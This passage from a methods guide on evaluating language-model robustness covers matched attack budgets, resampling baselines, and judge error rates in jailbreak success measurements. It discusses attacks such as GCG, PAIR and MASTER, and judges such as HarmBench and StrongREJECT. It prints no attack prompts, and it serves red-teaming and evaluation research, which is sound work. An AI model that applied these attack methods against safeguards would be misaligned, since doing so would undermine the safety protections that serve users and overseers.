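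Unmatched comparisons continued despite these criticisms. In 2026, Beyer and colleagues found that papers on attacks against language models usually report one setting, typically the one with the highest success rate that the budget allowed. They also found that a default setting can make a method look worse than it is. GCG is thought to need a lot of compute because most papers run it for its full number of steps, but it achieves substantial success rates with far fewer.

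### Scoring the worst of several seeds

A test can have an attack budget even if it doesn't search for failures. *ReCode* (2022), a robustness benchmark for models that write programs, makes five versions of each dataset for every type of perturbation, each with a different random seed. It scores the worst case, giving a model credit for a problem only if the model solves all five versions. The number of versions therefore works like the number of attempts in an attack.

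The number of versions tested per problem can have a large effect on the score. If a model solves each version independently with probability 0.9, it solves five out of five 59% of the time and ten out of ten 35% of the time. Real versions of a problem resemble each other, so the actual drop is smaller, but worst-of-five and worst-of-ten scores still measure different things.

ReCode includes the budget in the name of its measure, RP₅@1. The 5 is the number of versions, and the 1 is the number of programs the model writes for each. More versions make the test harder, while more programs make it easier, because a version counts as solved if any of its programs works.

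ReCode's conclusions also depend on whether the score is absolute or relative. Among models with 6 billion parameters, the CodeGen models had better worst-case scores than their rivals but did worse on two measures that relate the worst case to the clean score. A paper could therefore accurately describe them as either more or less robust.

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) keeps ReCode's five versions of each problem and one program per version, generated with greedy decoding. It also counts the problems on which the model solves only some of the five versions, an improvement that takes little extra work. If a team publishes the number of versions solved for each problem, readers can calculate the average score, the worst-of-five score, and the expected worst-case score for any smaller number of versions.

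### An attack with a resampling baseline

A resampling baseline tests the model on each unaltered input as many times as the attack is allowed to try. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its study of MASTER, a system in which one language model rewrites mathematics problems and checks that the meaning stays the same. MASTER makes up to 15 rewrites of each problem, in five parallel series of three, and stops when the model under test gets one wrong. Its failure rate is the share of problems that the model answered correctly in their original form but got wrong in some rewritten form.

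A larger budget raises the measured failure rate. With 15 rewrites per problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, MASTER found failures on 64% of problems for Llama 3 8B and 78% for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. With 50 rewrites, the rates were 88% and 97%. Hou and colleagues describe this as an average gain of 11.5 points over their main results, but their printed figures give about 21. The gap between the models shrank from 14 points to 9 as both rates approached 100%.

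For the baseline, Hou and colleagues sampled answers to the original problems "the same number of times" as MASTER had. The table shows how often at least one answer was wrong.

| Model and test | Original problem, repeated | Rewritten by MASTER |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 68.00% | 94.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, GSM8K | 39.33% | 61.67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 78.05% | 88.59% |
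| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, MATH-500 | 42.02% | 62.74% |

Rewriting the problems adds between 11 and 26 points to the failure rates, which is a real effect if the comparison is fair, but repeating the original problems already produces about two-thirds or more of each rate. These figures fit better with a model that often gets such problems wrong when it has to answer several times than with Hou and colleagues' conclusion that their attack caused most of the failures.

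Two details make the exact size of the effect uncertain. The repeated answers come from runs at temperature 0.6, while the MASTER column reuses the main results, which come from runs at temperature 0. Running MASTER at 0.6 would probably have raised its rates. The phrase "the same number of times" is also ambiguous. If MASTER succeeded on its second rewrite, the baseline for that problem may have got two attempts or the full 15. With only two, the baseline would be too low, because it would have had to stop whenever the attack succeeded. A fair baseline gets the same maximum number of attempts as the attack and stops at its own first success.

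Hou and colleagues also retested each successful rewrite five times. The models answered between 41% and 54% of them correctly, so a rewrite that counts as a failure in the main results is often one that the model gets right about half the time. The retest covered only the rewrites. Running the original problems five times as well would have shown how much harder the rewriting had made them.

Matching the number of attempts reversed one of the paper's comparisons. In the main results for Llama 3.2 1B, the failure rate is 94.00% with MASTER and 78.67% with GSM-Plus, a fixed set of GSM8K problems altered with human help. In an appendix, Hou and colleagues gave the methods equal numbers of attempts, and GSM-Plus had the higher rate, at 96.70%. GSM-Plus also had the higher rate for the DeepSeek model, at 84.00% against 61.67%. MASTER still has the advantage of needing no human work, but it exposes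 more failures than GSM-Plus only when the numbers of attempts are unequal.

### Choosing a unit

Two attacks with equal budgets in one unit can have very different budgets in another. Beyer and colleagues report how much computation two common attacks on safety training use. For each request, GCG with its default settings uses 256,000 forward passes (single runs of an input through the model) and 500 backward passes, which require access to the weights. It then draws one response for the judge. PAIR, which needs only the model's text output, draws up to 60 responses from the model under test and 60 from a helper model. At 500 tokens per response, that comes to about 60,000 forward passes.

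GCG uses more than four times as many forward passes as PAIR, but PAIR uses up to 60 times as many responses from the model under test, so which method is more efficient depends on the unit. Even with a single method, the unit can change which model takes more effort to test. In the MASTER study, finding a failure on GSM8K took an average of 12.2 queries for Llama 3 8B and 11.6 for the DeepSeek model, but testing a problem took 48.8 seconds for Llama and 61.3 seconds for DeepSeek.

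Each of the common units suits a different purpose:

- Queries are easy to count and to repeat, and they matter most for hosted models, whose providers can limit or block a user who sends too many. They ignore the length of the responses and any work on the team's own machines.
- FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations in a computation, don't depend on the hardware. Calculating them requires the size of the model, which many providers keep secret.
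- Time shows whether a test is practical, but a second team can compare it only on the same hardware and under a similar load.
- Money combines the cost of several models in one figure that anyone can understand. Prices change, so the figure needs a date and the price per token.

For most robustness tests, the best choice is to set the limit in queries and publish input and output token counts for every model, including helpers and judges. Readers can then work out the cost at current prices and, for open-weight models, estimate the FLOPs.

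Some papers report the mean number of queries per success. If that mean covers only successful searches, it omits the queries used in failed ones, and the same problem arises with any other unit. Suppose a search succeeds on 50 of 100 items after 10 queries each and gives up on the other 50 after 1,000 each. The mean over the successes is 10 queries, but dividing all 50,500 queries by the 50 successes gives 1,010.

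One objection to matched budgets is that any budget favours some methods over others. Yoo and colleagues found that a limit of 100 queries favours methods that start fast, while a limit of 20,000 favours those that start slowly but end with better results. Beyer and colleagues add that how practical a method is depends on the attacker's situation. Sending thousands of similar requests may be cheap, but a provider can easily notice the pattern. A method that uses more computation in private and sends one request is harder to detect.

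The objection is right about any single budget, but plotting success across the whole range of budgets answers most of it. If one method is ahead at every budget, the choice of limit doesn't matter. If the curves cross, readers can use the crossing point to decide when to prefer each method. Plotting a curve still requires choosing a unit of effort, so when two methods use effort differently, the team should plot success against queries and against computation separately. It can call one method better without qualification only if that method wins on both plots.

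### Running a matched comparison

Beyer and colleagues recommend either giving every method or model the same budget and comparing success rates, or fixing a success rate, such as 50%, and comparing the budget each one needs to reach it. Model A reaches 50% after 14 attempts, but model B never does, because attacks can't succeed on nine-tenths of its items. A fixed budget always yields a success rate, so it is the safer default.

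The limit should depend on what the test is meant to measure. A team that wants to know how typos affect ordinary users needs K = 1, or perhaps 3 if people tend to try again after a bad answer. For a test of resistance to deliberate attacks, the limit should reflect how many attempts an attacker could realistically make, and the team should choose it before seeing any results. Otherwise the team could pick the point on the curve where its own method looks best.

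Plotting success against budget requires no extra runs if the team saves the result of every attempt. For a search, it records the attempt on which each item first succeeded. The success rate at a budget of 10 is then the share of items that succeeded by the tenth attempt. For independent samples, a better estimate uses all the data. If c of an item's n attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of K attempts includes at least one success is:

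best-of-K success = 1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. With 2 successes in 50 attempts, the best-of-10 success rate is 36%. The team calculates this rate for each item and averages over the items.

The curve should stop at the number of attempts the team made. An item with a 1% chance of failure per attempt has a 61% chance of not failing in 50 attempts, in which case it will look completely safe. Over 392 attempts, it would almost certainly fail at least once. Saving individual attempts also helps other researchers. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

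Every comparison that allows more than one attempt needs a resampling baseline with the same attempt limit, temperature, output limit and judge as the attack. This applies to typos as well as attacks. Suppose a model answers five typo-ridden versions of each question and gets at least one wrong on 30% of questions. If it also gets at least one wrong on 22% of questions when it answers the clean version five times, the typos account for only 8 of those 30 points. With greedy decoding on a deterministic server, the answers to the clean version never vary, so the team can skip the baseline.

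One-shot and best-of-K results belong in separate columns, with K in the heading. If a table mixes them, readers may compare 0.89 with 0.31 as if both came from the same number of attempts. The accompanying text can state the whole budget in a sentence or two, for example: "The attack tries at most 50 altered inputs per question, with at most two synonyms per sentence and one response to each input at temperature 0.7. It has access only to the model's text, does not restart, and stops at the first wrong answer."

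## Scoring the answers the same way

Two teams can get identical outputs from a model and still report different scores because they mark the outputs differently. In a multiple-choice test, the scoring rule may fail to find the answer in the text. A safety test often has no answer key, so a judge has to decide whether a response is harmful, and may decide wrongly. Either error can look like a loss of robustness, because a perturbation can change how a model phrases its answer without changing the answer.

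### Four ways to score a multiple-choice answer

Suppose a model answers the skin question, whose right answer is B, with "Skin stretches and bends. Answer: (B)". Four common scoring rules treat this output differently:

| Scoring rule | What it does here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | Compares the letters as the first token. "Skin" has 90%, C has 3% and B has 2%, so it takes C | Wrong |
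| Exact match | Requires the whole output to be "B" | Wrong |
| Extraction by rule | Looks for a letter right after "Answer:" but meets a bracket | No answer found |
| Model as judge | Compares the output with the reference answer | Right |

The probabilities are invented, but the extraction rule comes from Wang and colleagues. They search each response for five patterns in order, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, and then try a looser one. None of them allows an opening bracket before the letter. As printed, the first pattern also accepts any letter that follows "answer" and a space, even at the start of a word, so it would extract option I from the "is" in "The answer is B". This probably did little harm, because the team had GPT-4o-mini extract the letter from every response and used the patterns only as a fallback. A team that relies on patterns alone should first test them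 on a few dozen real outputs.

Scoring by option probabilities avoids extraction, but it needs access to the probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, notes that OpenAI's interface returns them only for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens. The method also doesn't let the model reason before it answers. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) addresses this by letting two of its models write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before it compares the probabilities of the option letters. It uses a different procedure for a third model, so part of any gap between that model and the others could come from the scoring.

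A team also needs a rule for handling outputs from which it can't extract an answer. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that accept images as well as text, counts them as wrong. *On-Policy Consistency Training* excludes them from the accuracy figure and reports the extraction rate separately. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 clean questions right, and the team can extract an answer from every output. With typos in the questions, extraction fails for ten outputs, and 72 of the other 90 are right. Counting the ten as wrong lowers accuracy by 8 points, to 72%, while excluding them leaves it at 80% (72 ÷ 90). If the team reports the number of failed extractions in each condition, readers can calculate both figures.

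Answers extracted by a model also need checking. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, used GPT-4o to review 100 extracted answers, and it flagged five. A person then checked those five and ten of the others, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. In the clear error, the model had revised its answer midway and the extractor missed the revision. The paper reports that the extractor was 98–99% accurate, but no person checked the remaining 85 answers, so the true figure could be lower.

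### How much sensitivity comes from rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier papers blamed on models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions but not the questions. For multiple-choice tests, the templates also varied the option labels and the requested answer format. The team scored the multiple-choice tests once by option probabilities and once by using Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which was given the question, the reference answer and the output.

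On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% under probability scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a misprint for 1.7.) Random guessing would score about 25%, so probability scoring probably failed completely on some templates. Four of the 12 templates number the options instead of lettering them, and others ask for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", which doesn't begin with the letter.

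The models' ranking also became more stable. The table gives the average correlation between rankings of the same four open-weight models under different templates, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With only four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so these figures are rough. A judge isn't always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a rule that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and the correlation was 0.96 whether they scored answers with the rule or the judge.

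This is good evidence that crude scoring exaggerates the effect of templates on average scores, but weaker evidence that models answer consistently. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% of the questions had the same result every time, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Almost half of the GPQA questions therefore changed result at least once, though Hua and colleagues present these rates as further support for their claim. Rigid scoring can't explain those changes, because people marked the answers.

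The study also didn't test typos or rewritten questions, so it offers little evidence about either. Some of Brittlebench's padding results, though, look like failures to produce a readable letter, the kind of error Hua and colleagues describe. A team can check its results by scoring its saved outputs with both a rule and a judge. If the score drops 9 points under the rule but only 3 under the judge, the rule probably caused most of the drop.

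Later work suggests that judges have a similar weakness. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judge prompts meant to be equivalent produce systematically different judgments. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, notes that the effect is hard to separate from the judge's run-to-run noise. Neither paper repeats the experiment in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where Hua and colleagues used essentially one judge prompt per benchmark and so couldn't see how much the wording of that prompt mattered.

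They tried a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge. Average scores hardly changed, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points with the GPT judge and 2.0 with the Gemini judge. Most of that model's apparent sensitivity to templates may therefore have come from the judge.

Judges are most reliable when they only have to match an answer to a key. Hua and colleagues measured agreement between the judge and people with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 1.00 on OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice test, but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories in their own words.

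### How judge errors change a measured rate

Two rates determine how much a judge's mistakes distort a score. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. A "success" can be a right answer or an attack that worked, depending on the test.

Let α be the true success rate. Real successes make up a share α of the outputs, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge accepts a fraction FPR of those by mistake. Adding the two gives:

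expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can appear to differ. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The TPR and FPR in the table follow from these figures.

| | System A | System B |
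|---|---|---|
| True rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The calculation gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B. The judge misses more real successes on A and accepts more failures on B, but this difference doesn't show up in its overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

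The formula also shows what happens to a drop in accuracy. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on clean and changed questions, then:

measured drop = (TPR − FPR) × true drop

A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 would measure a true drop of 10 points as 6. If the error rates differ between conditions, the measured score can drop even when the true score doesn't. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right with and without typos, but the judge's TPR falls from 0.95 to 0.90 because the typos make the model's answers messier. The measured score then falls by 4 points.

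Beyer and colleagues found a published comparison whose conclusion depends on whether an automated judge or humans label the responses. OpenAI researchers had tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. The judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, according to figures Beyer and colleagues read from a chart. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Under the human labels in the same paper's appendix, the rates were 92% and 90%, a gap that would arise by chance about 38% of the time. The models may still differ in safety, but most of the apparent gap came from the judge, which underestimated Claude's safety rate by 11.1 points and o1's by 4.5.

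### Correcting the rate, and when the correction fails

Solving the formula for α gives a corrected rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. A team estimates the TPR and FPR by labelling some outputs by hand and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts.

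The denominator, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts real successes and failures equally often has a J of 0, which makes the correction impossible. The closer J is to 0, the more the correction magnifies any error in the measured rate. If that rate is off by 3 points, the corrected rate is off by 5 points when J is 0.6 and by 30 when J is 0.1. The correction can also produce a negative rate when the measured rate is below the estimated FPR.

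Too few hand labels are another problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labels. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1, but the measured rate of 0.3 corrects to exactly 0, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. For system B, which has the same error rates but a true rate of 0.5, the paper's variance formula gives a width of about 0.18 with 200 labels. Narrowing it to 0.1 would take about 640 labels, even with an unlimited number of judged outputs.

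The correction can also make a comparison worse if the error rates come from another model. Applying system A's error rates to system B gives (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.73. The uncorrected gap between the two systems was 14 points, and the "corrected" gap is 23, although the true gap is zero. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled outputs differ from the tested ones, provided that TPR and FPR stay the same. That condition often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, estimated J for two judges on answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

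| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, using the same error rates for two models can make the worse one appear better. Fiedler reports a case in which the corrected difference was negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. The same problem can arise in a robustness test when clean and changed questions share error rates, so each condition needs its own labels.

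Those labels also allow a simpler correction that doesn't divide by J. The team hand-labels a random sample of the outputs the judge accepted and another of those it rejected, then calculates:

α = measured rate × share of accepted outputs that are real successes + (1 − measured rate) × share of rejected outputs that are real successes

For system B, 75% of the accepted outputs and 12.5% of the rejected ones are real successes, so α is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.5. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise, but doesn't magnify the error as the first formula does. The labels must come from the outputs under test, because these two percentages depend on the true rate.

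### False positives over many attempts

A small false positive rate matters much more in best-of-K tests than in one-shot tests. Suppose every attempt truly fails, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the outputs. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64

The test would then report a success rate of about 64% for an attack that never worked. A one-shot test with the same judge would report only 2%.

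This is close to a worst case because it assumes the judge's errors are independent. A judge may instead repeat the same mistake on a few items. If it accepts 20% of the failures on a tenth of the items and none on the rest, it still accepts 2% on average, but only about 10% of the items get a false success in 50 attempts. A team can find out which case is closer to the truth by checking the accepted outputs by hand, as Beyer and colleagues recommend, particularly for tests with many attempts. Checking by hand removes false successes but doesn't recover real ones that the judge missed.

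### How far judges disagree

Beyer and colleagues also compared two common judges on 5,269,564 outputs. They ran ten attacks on 25 models, using 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, and the other was StrongREJECT's, built on the much smaller Gemma 2B.

StrongREJECT's judge gave consistently lower success rates, as Beyer and colleagues expected from its stricter definition of success. The size of the gap varied, with differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. Even four models derived from the same Mistral 7B showed different gaps. Changing the judge could therefore change how attacks and models rank, including which model looks safest.

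The comparison has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate. Beyer and colleagues argue that wherever the two judges differ, at least one must disagree with human judgment. This holds only if human judgment follows a single definition of success, since people applying different definitions could also disagree.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), by a team that overlaps with Beyer's, collected the missing human labels. The team ran five attacks on four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests. People then rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or higher as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid people to label the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

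The team then tested four judges on a balanced set of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged 57% according to the text, but 53% according to a figure caption. The paper describes this as no better than a coin flip and attributes it to shifts in the outputs, since attacks can produce garbled text, models have different styles, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others. HarmBench's classifier scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

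The near-chance result applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. This selection excluded the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly and kept the harmless responses that at least one judge had misclassified. Accuracy over all outputs would probably be much higher.

An attack success rate still depends on the flagged outputs, and by the paper's counts, only 1,437 of those 6,642 (22%) were harmful. (The text swaps the percentages for these counts, but the rest of the paper fits the counts.) In one comparison, the best-of-N attack had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that were harmful. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so false positives have many chances to accumulate. The correction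 is rough, because a request with several flagged outputs is more likely to include a real success than a request with one.

The team proposes two datasets:

- ReliableBench keeps the 41 types of request on which the judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Because the team chose them using the same labels, the gain may be smaller on new outputs. It may also leave out subtle harms, such as propaganda, that are hard to judge but still matter.
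- JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges was right. It suits people who want to test a new judge, but a low score on it doesn't show how the judge would do on ordinary outputs.

### A procedure for judged outputs

Before scoring anything, the team should write down what counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities and found that complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. No judge can score such requests reliably without a clear definition. The team can then follow four steps:

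1. Fix the judge's version and prompt. Save the weights or use a dated snapshot, and publish the full prompt and any threshold for turning a score into a verdict. Use the same judge for every result in a comparison, and rescore older outputs instead of copying their published rates.
2. Fix the output length, both for the model under test and for the text the judge sees. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured success rates fall as outputs get longer. Beyer and colleagues favour judging the complete response, because that is what a user would read.
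3. Label a sample by hand for each model and each condition, such as clean questions, typos, or a particular attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest about 100 outputs for each new attack or defence. The people who label them shouldn't see the judge's verdicts or know which condition an output came from.
4. Report the error rates separately for each model and condition, alongside the raw and corrected success rates. One overall accuracy figure would have hidden the difference between systems A and B.

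A sample of 100 will reveal a judge that fails badly, but not a small bias. With 50 real failures and a false positive rate of 16%, the estimated rate has a standard deviation of about 5 points. If a paper's main claim depends on a gap of 3 points, the team needs more labels.

Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing view that language is too ambiguous for perfect rules, and that automated judges, though imperfect, are the only practical option at scale. Having people label every output is indeed impractical. At one output a minute, Beyer and colleagues' own comparison would have taken nearly 88,000 hours. But people could still check a sample, since 100 labels for each of six models in two conditions would take about 20 hours at the same speed. Simple answers take even less time. In the study by Hua and colleagues, three students each compared 3,600 answers with a key in about six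 hours, for a $75 gift card apiece.

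## Testing whether a measured drop is real

Even when a team fixes the inputs, settings, model and scoring, a measured drop can come from chance. The test includes only some of the possible questions and generated typos, and the model might answer differently on another run. A few short calculations show whether the drop is larger than chance would normally produce, though they can't remove the uncertainty.

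### How much a sample can show

Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 items, a rate of 50%. The usual 95% interval for a rate p measured on n items is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 150 items, the 95% confidence interval here runs from 42% to 58%. If many teams each drew 150 items from the same source, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

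The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model fails on none of 100 items, the formula gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, as if failure were impossible. A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate at which zero failures would not be unlikely. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 items is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the upper limit is about 3%. When there are no failures in n items, this limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a failure rate of 0.3% takes about 1,000 items with no failures.

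Both calculations assume that the items are independent. If the 150 trials were 30 questions in five wordings each, and all five wordings of a question always gave the same result, the sample would contain only 30 independent results, and the interval would run from 32% to 68%. Most real tests fall between full independence and this case.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A robustness test asks the model each question twice, once clean and once changed, so a team can compare the two answers item by item. In this invented example, 500 questions give a clean score of 80% and a changed score of 76%:

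| | Right on changed text | Wrong on changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 360 | 40 |
| Wrong on clean text | 20 | 80 |

The typos broke 40 answers and repaired 20, a net loss of 20 answers, or 4 points. McNemar's test ignores the 440 questions whose result stayed the same. If the typos did no harm on balance, each of the 60 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

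(breaks − repairs)² ÷ (breaks + repairs) = 20² ÷ 60 = 6.7

The p-value is about 0.01, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 100 tests. The 95% interval for the drop is about 1 to 7 points. If the team treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions, the p-value would be about 0.13, and the team would probably dismiss a real effect. Pairing the results by question helps because a hard question is usually hard in both versions, so its difficulty cancels out.

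The team then repeats the clean run unchanged. Fifteen correct answers become wrong and 15 wrong answers become correct, so the score stays at 80%. Run-to-run noise adds about equally to both kinds of change, which makes McNemar's test less sensitive but doesn't bias it. With 30 random flips, the net change has a standard deviation of about 5.5 answers, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the 4-point drop, a net loss of 20 answers. But the team can't claim that typos changed 60 answers, because about 30 would have changed anyway.

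Some teams test only the questions that the model got right on the first clean run. Accuracy on these questions starts at 100% and can only fall, so any variation between runs shows up as a drop. In the example, the model would get 15 of the 400 correct questions wrong on a second clean run, an apparent drop of 3.75 points on unchanged text.

The share of answers that flip determines how many questions a test needs. With 12% flipping, as here, 500 questions give a margin of about 3 points either way, and about 1,150 give a margin of 2. The same calculation can help explain why the two teams measured drops of 3 and 9 points. If each team had tested its own set of 100 questions with this flip rate, the 6-point gap between their drops would have a margin of almost 10 points, so chance could explain it. With 500 questions each, the margin would be about 4 points, and the teams should look for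 a difference in method.

Romanou and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning. Across 83,870 items, reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers and made 1,454 correct answers wrong, for a statistic of 788. The total probably includes several versions of each question, clean and perturbed, so the items aren't independent. But even a quarter of that statistic would be very strong evidence of an effect.

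Large samples can also make tiny effects significant. In the same analysis, perturbations lowered Claude's accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it. The difference between these drops had a p-value of about 0.005, but it is only 0.41 points, which Romanou and colleagues describe as quite small. A paper should therefore report the drop and its interval along with the p-value. It should also state how many tests the team ran. Fifteen perturbations on eight models make 120 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05, about six would look significant even if no perturbation had any effect.

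### Flips behind an unchanged average

McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between breaks and repairs. Like the average score, it misses flips that cancel out.

Tran's confusable words changed about fifty answers, or about 4% of ARC-Challenge, but had almost no effect on the averages. Run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain these changes because Tran's harness never samples a token, so almost all of them must come from the edit.

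Hidden flips may be acceptable for a leaderboard. But if a company has checked a model's answers to its customers' 50 most common questions, a 4% flip rate means that about two of those questions may get a different result when a customer makes a small mistake.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting three accuracies over several paraphrases of each question: the share of questions the model gets right in every wording, the average accuracy across wordings, and the share it gets right in at least one. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in every wording, 15 wrong in every wording, and the other 25 right in half the wordings. Its three accuracies are 60%, 72.5% and 85%. The 25-point gap between the first and last is the share of questions it gets right in some wordings but not others. This gap grows with the number of wordings, and random sampling can produce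 one even when the wording stays the same, so it should be compared with the gap from resampling answers to a single wording the same number of times.

### Items, perturbations and repeated runs

Results vary for three reasons. Some questions are harder than others, some perturbations of a question do more damage than others, and the model may answer the same text differently on another run. If 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of all the results divides into three parts:

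total variance = variance between items + variance between perturbations of an item + variance between runs of the same text

Brittlebench estimates the first two. Suppose a model answers ten questions in four wordings each. It gets five questions right in every wording, two wrong in every wording, and three right in half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 65%, so the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The variance across wordings is 0.25 for each of the last three questions and zero for the other seven, which averages 0.075. Wording therefore accounts for 0.075 ÷ 0.2275, or 33%, of the total variance.

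But a model that guessed on those three questions could produce the same results even if the wording made no difference. With one run per wording, the calculation can't distinguish a sensitive model from an inconsistent one. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the perturbation share as an upper bound, because they ran each question only once under each perturbation. Their derivation assumes that run-to-run variation is negligible under nearly deterministic decoding, which is risky for hosted models even at temperature zero.

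Perturbations reportedly account for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. For a model with 75% accuracy overall, a share of one half would mean that two randomly chosen versions of the same question give different results about 19% of the time.

The perturbation share also depends on the benchmark. It exceeds half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions dominate on the other four multiple-choice tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level on MMLU and GPQA, so they now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. For GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation. A model that guesses gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others, which raises the perturbation share. Romanou and colleagues point out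 that harsher perturbations would also raise it, so the shares are comparable only between models tested with the same set of perturbations.

Running the clean and changed versions twice each would separate the effect of the change from run-to-run noise. In the 500-question example, 6% of results differed between two clean runs and 12% differed between the clean and changed runs, so noise accounts for about half of the differences between versions. Two runs of a few hundred questions are enough for a rough estimate.

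Knowing the three parts also helps a team decide how to use a limited budget. Extra runs reduce only the run-to-run part. Extra questions reduce all three when the generator draws new typos for each question, because lucky and unlucky draws average out over the test. A shared change, such as a new prompt template, can raise the score on every question if it happens to suit the model. Adding questions won't average out that effect, so the team has to test more templates.

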